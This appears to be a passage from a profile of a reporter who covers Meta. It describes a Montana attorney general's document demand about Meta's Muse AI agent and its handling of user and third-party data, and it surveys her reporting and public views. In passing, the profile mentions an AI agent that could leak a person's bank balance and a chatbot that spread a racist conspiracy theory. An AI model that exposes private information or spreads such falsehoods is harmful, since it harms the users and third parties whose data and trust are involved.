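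MadRobot's *Montana AG leads multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) described Knudsen's demand that Meta provide every document on how the company uses Muse users' data, minors' use of the agent, and any profile it created "for every person in the user's life". Meta had 30 days to respond. Knudsen's office didn't name the other states. A demand for documents comes before any decision to sue, so the allegations remained unproven in early December.

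The people in Murphy's June article disagreed about whether Wang could build a good enough model. The investigation doesn't settle that disagreement, because an agent can leak someone's bank balance even when it runs on an excellent model. But it makes the commercial problem harder, because Meta needs people to trust Muse with their private information. An earlier FT article, which the podcast page lists without an author, reported that Meta would mine people's conversations with its AI to help target advertising.

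### Murphy's views on AI

Murphy has reported on a chatbot that spread a racist conspiracy theory and on companies' efforts to weaken AI regulation. Much of her work on Meta is also about Zuckerberg's power to reorganise a huge company around his own idea of superintelligence while investors knew little about the plan. Murphy has made no known public statement on how dangerous advanced AI might be, whether companies should slow down, or what the EU's rules should require, though readers could easily find reasons for concern in her stories.

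She came closest to making a prediction when she wrote about the robot that applied her eyelash extensions, saying that "disruption is coming to the sector". In July 2025 she left her question about Zuckerberg's chances unanswered. She reposted a reader who called Grok's behaviour "astonishingly" strange, but the reader was also recommending her article, and reporters often repost recommendations of their work. She is more likely to have given opinions on podcasts, but the published descriptions include only Ahmed's questions.
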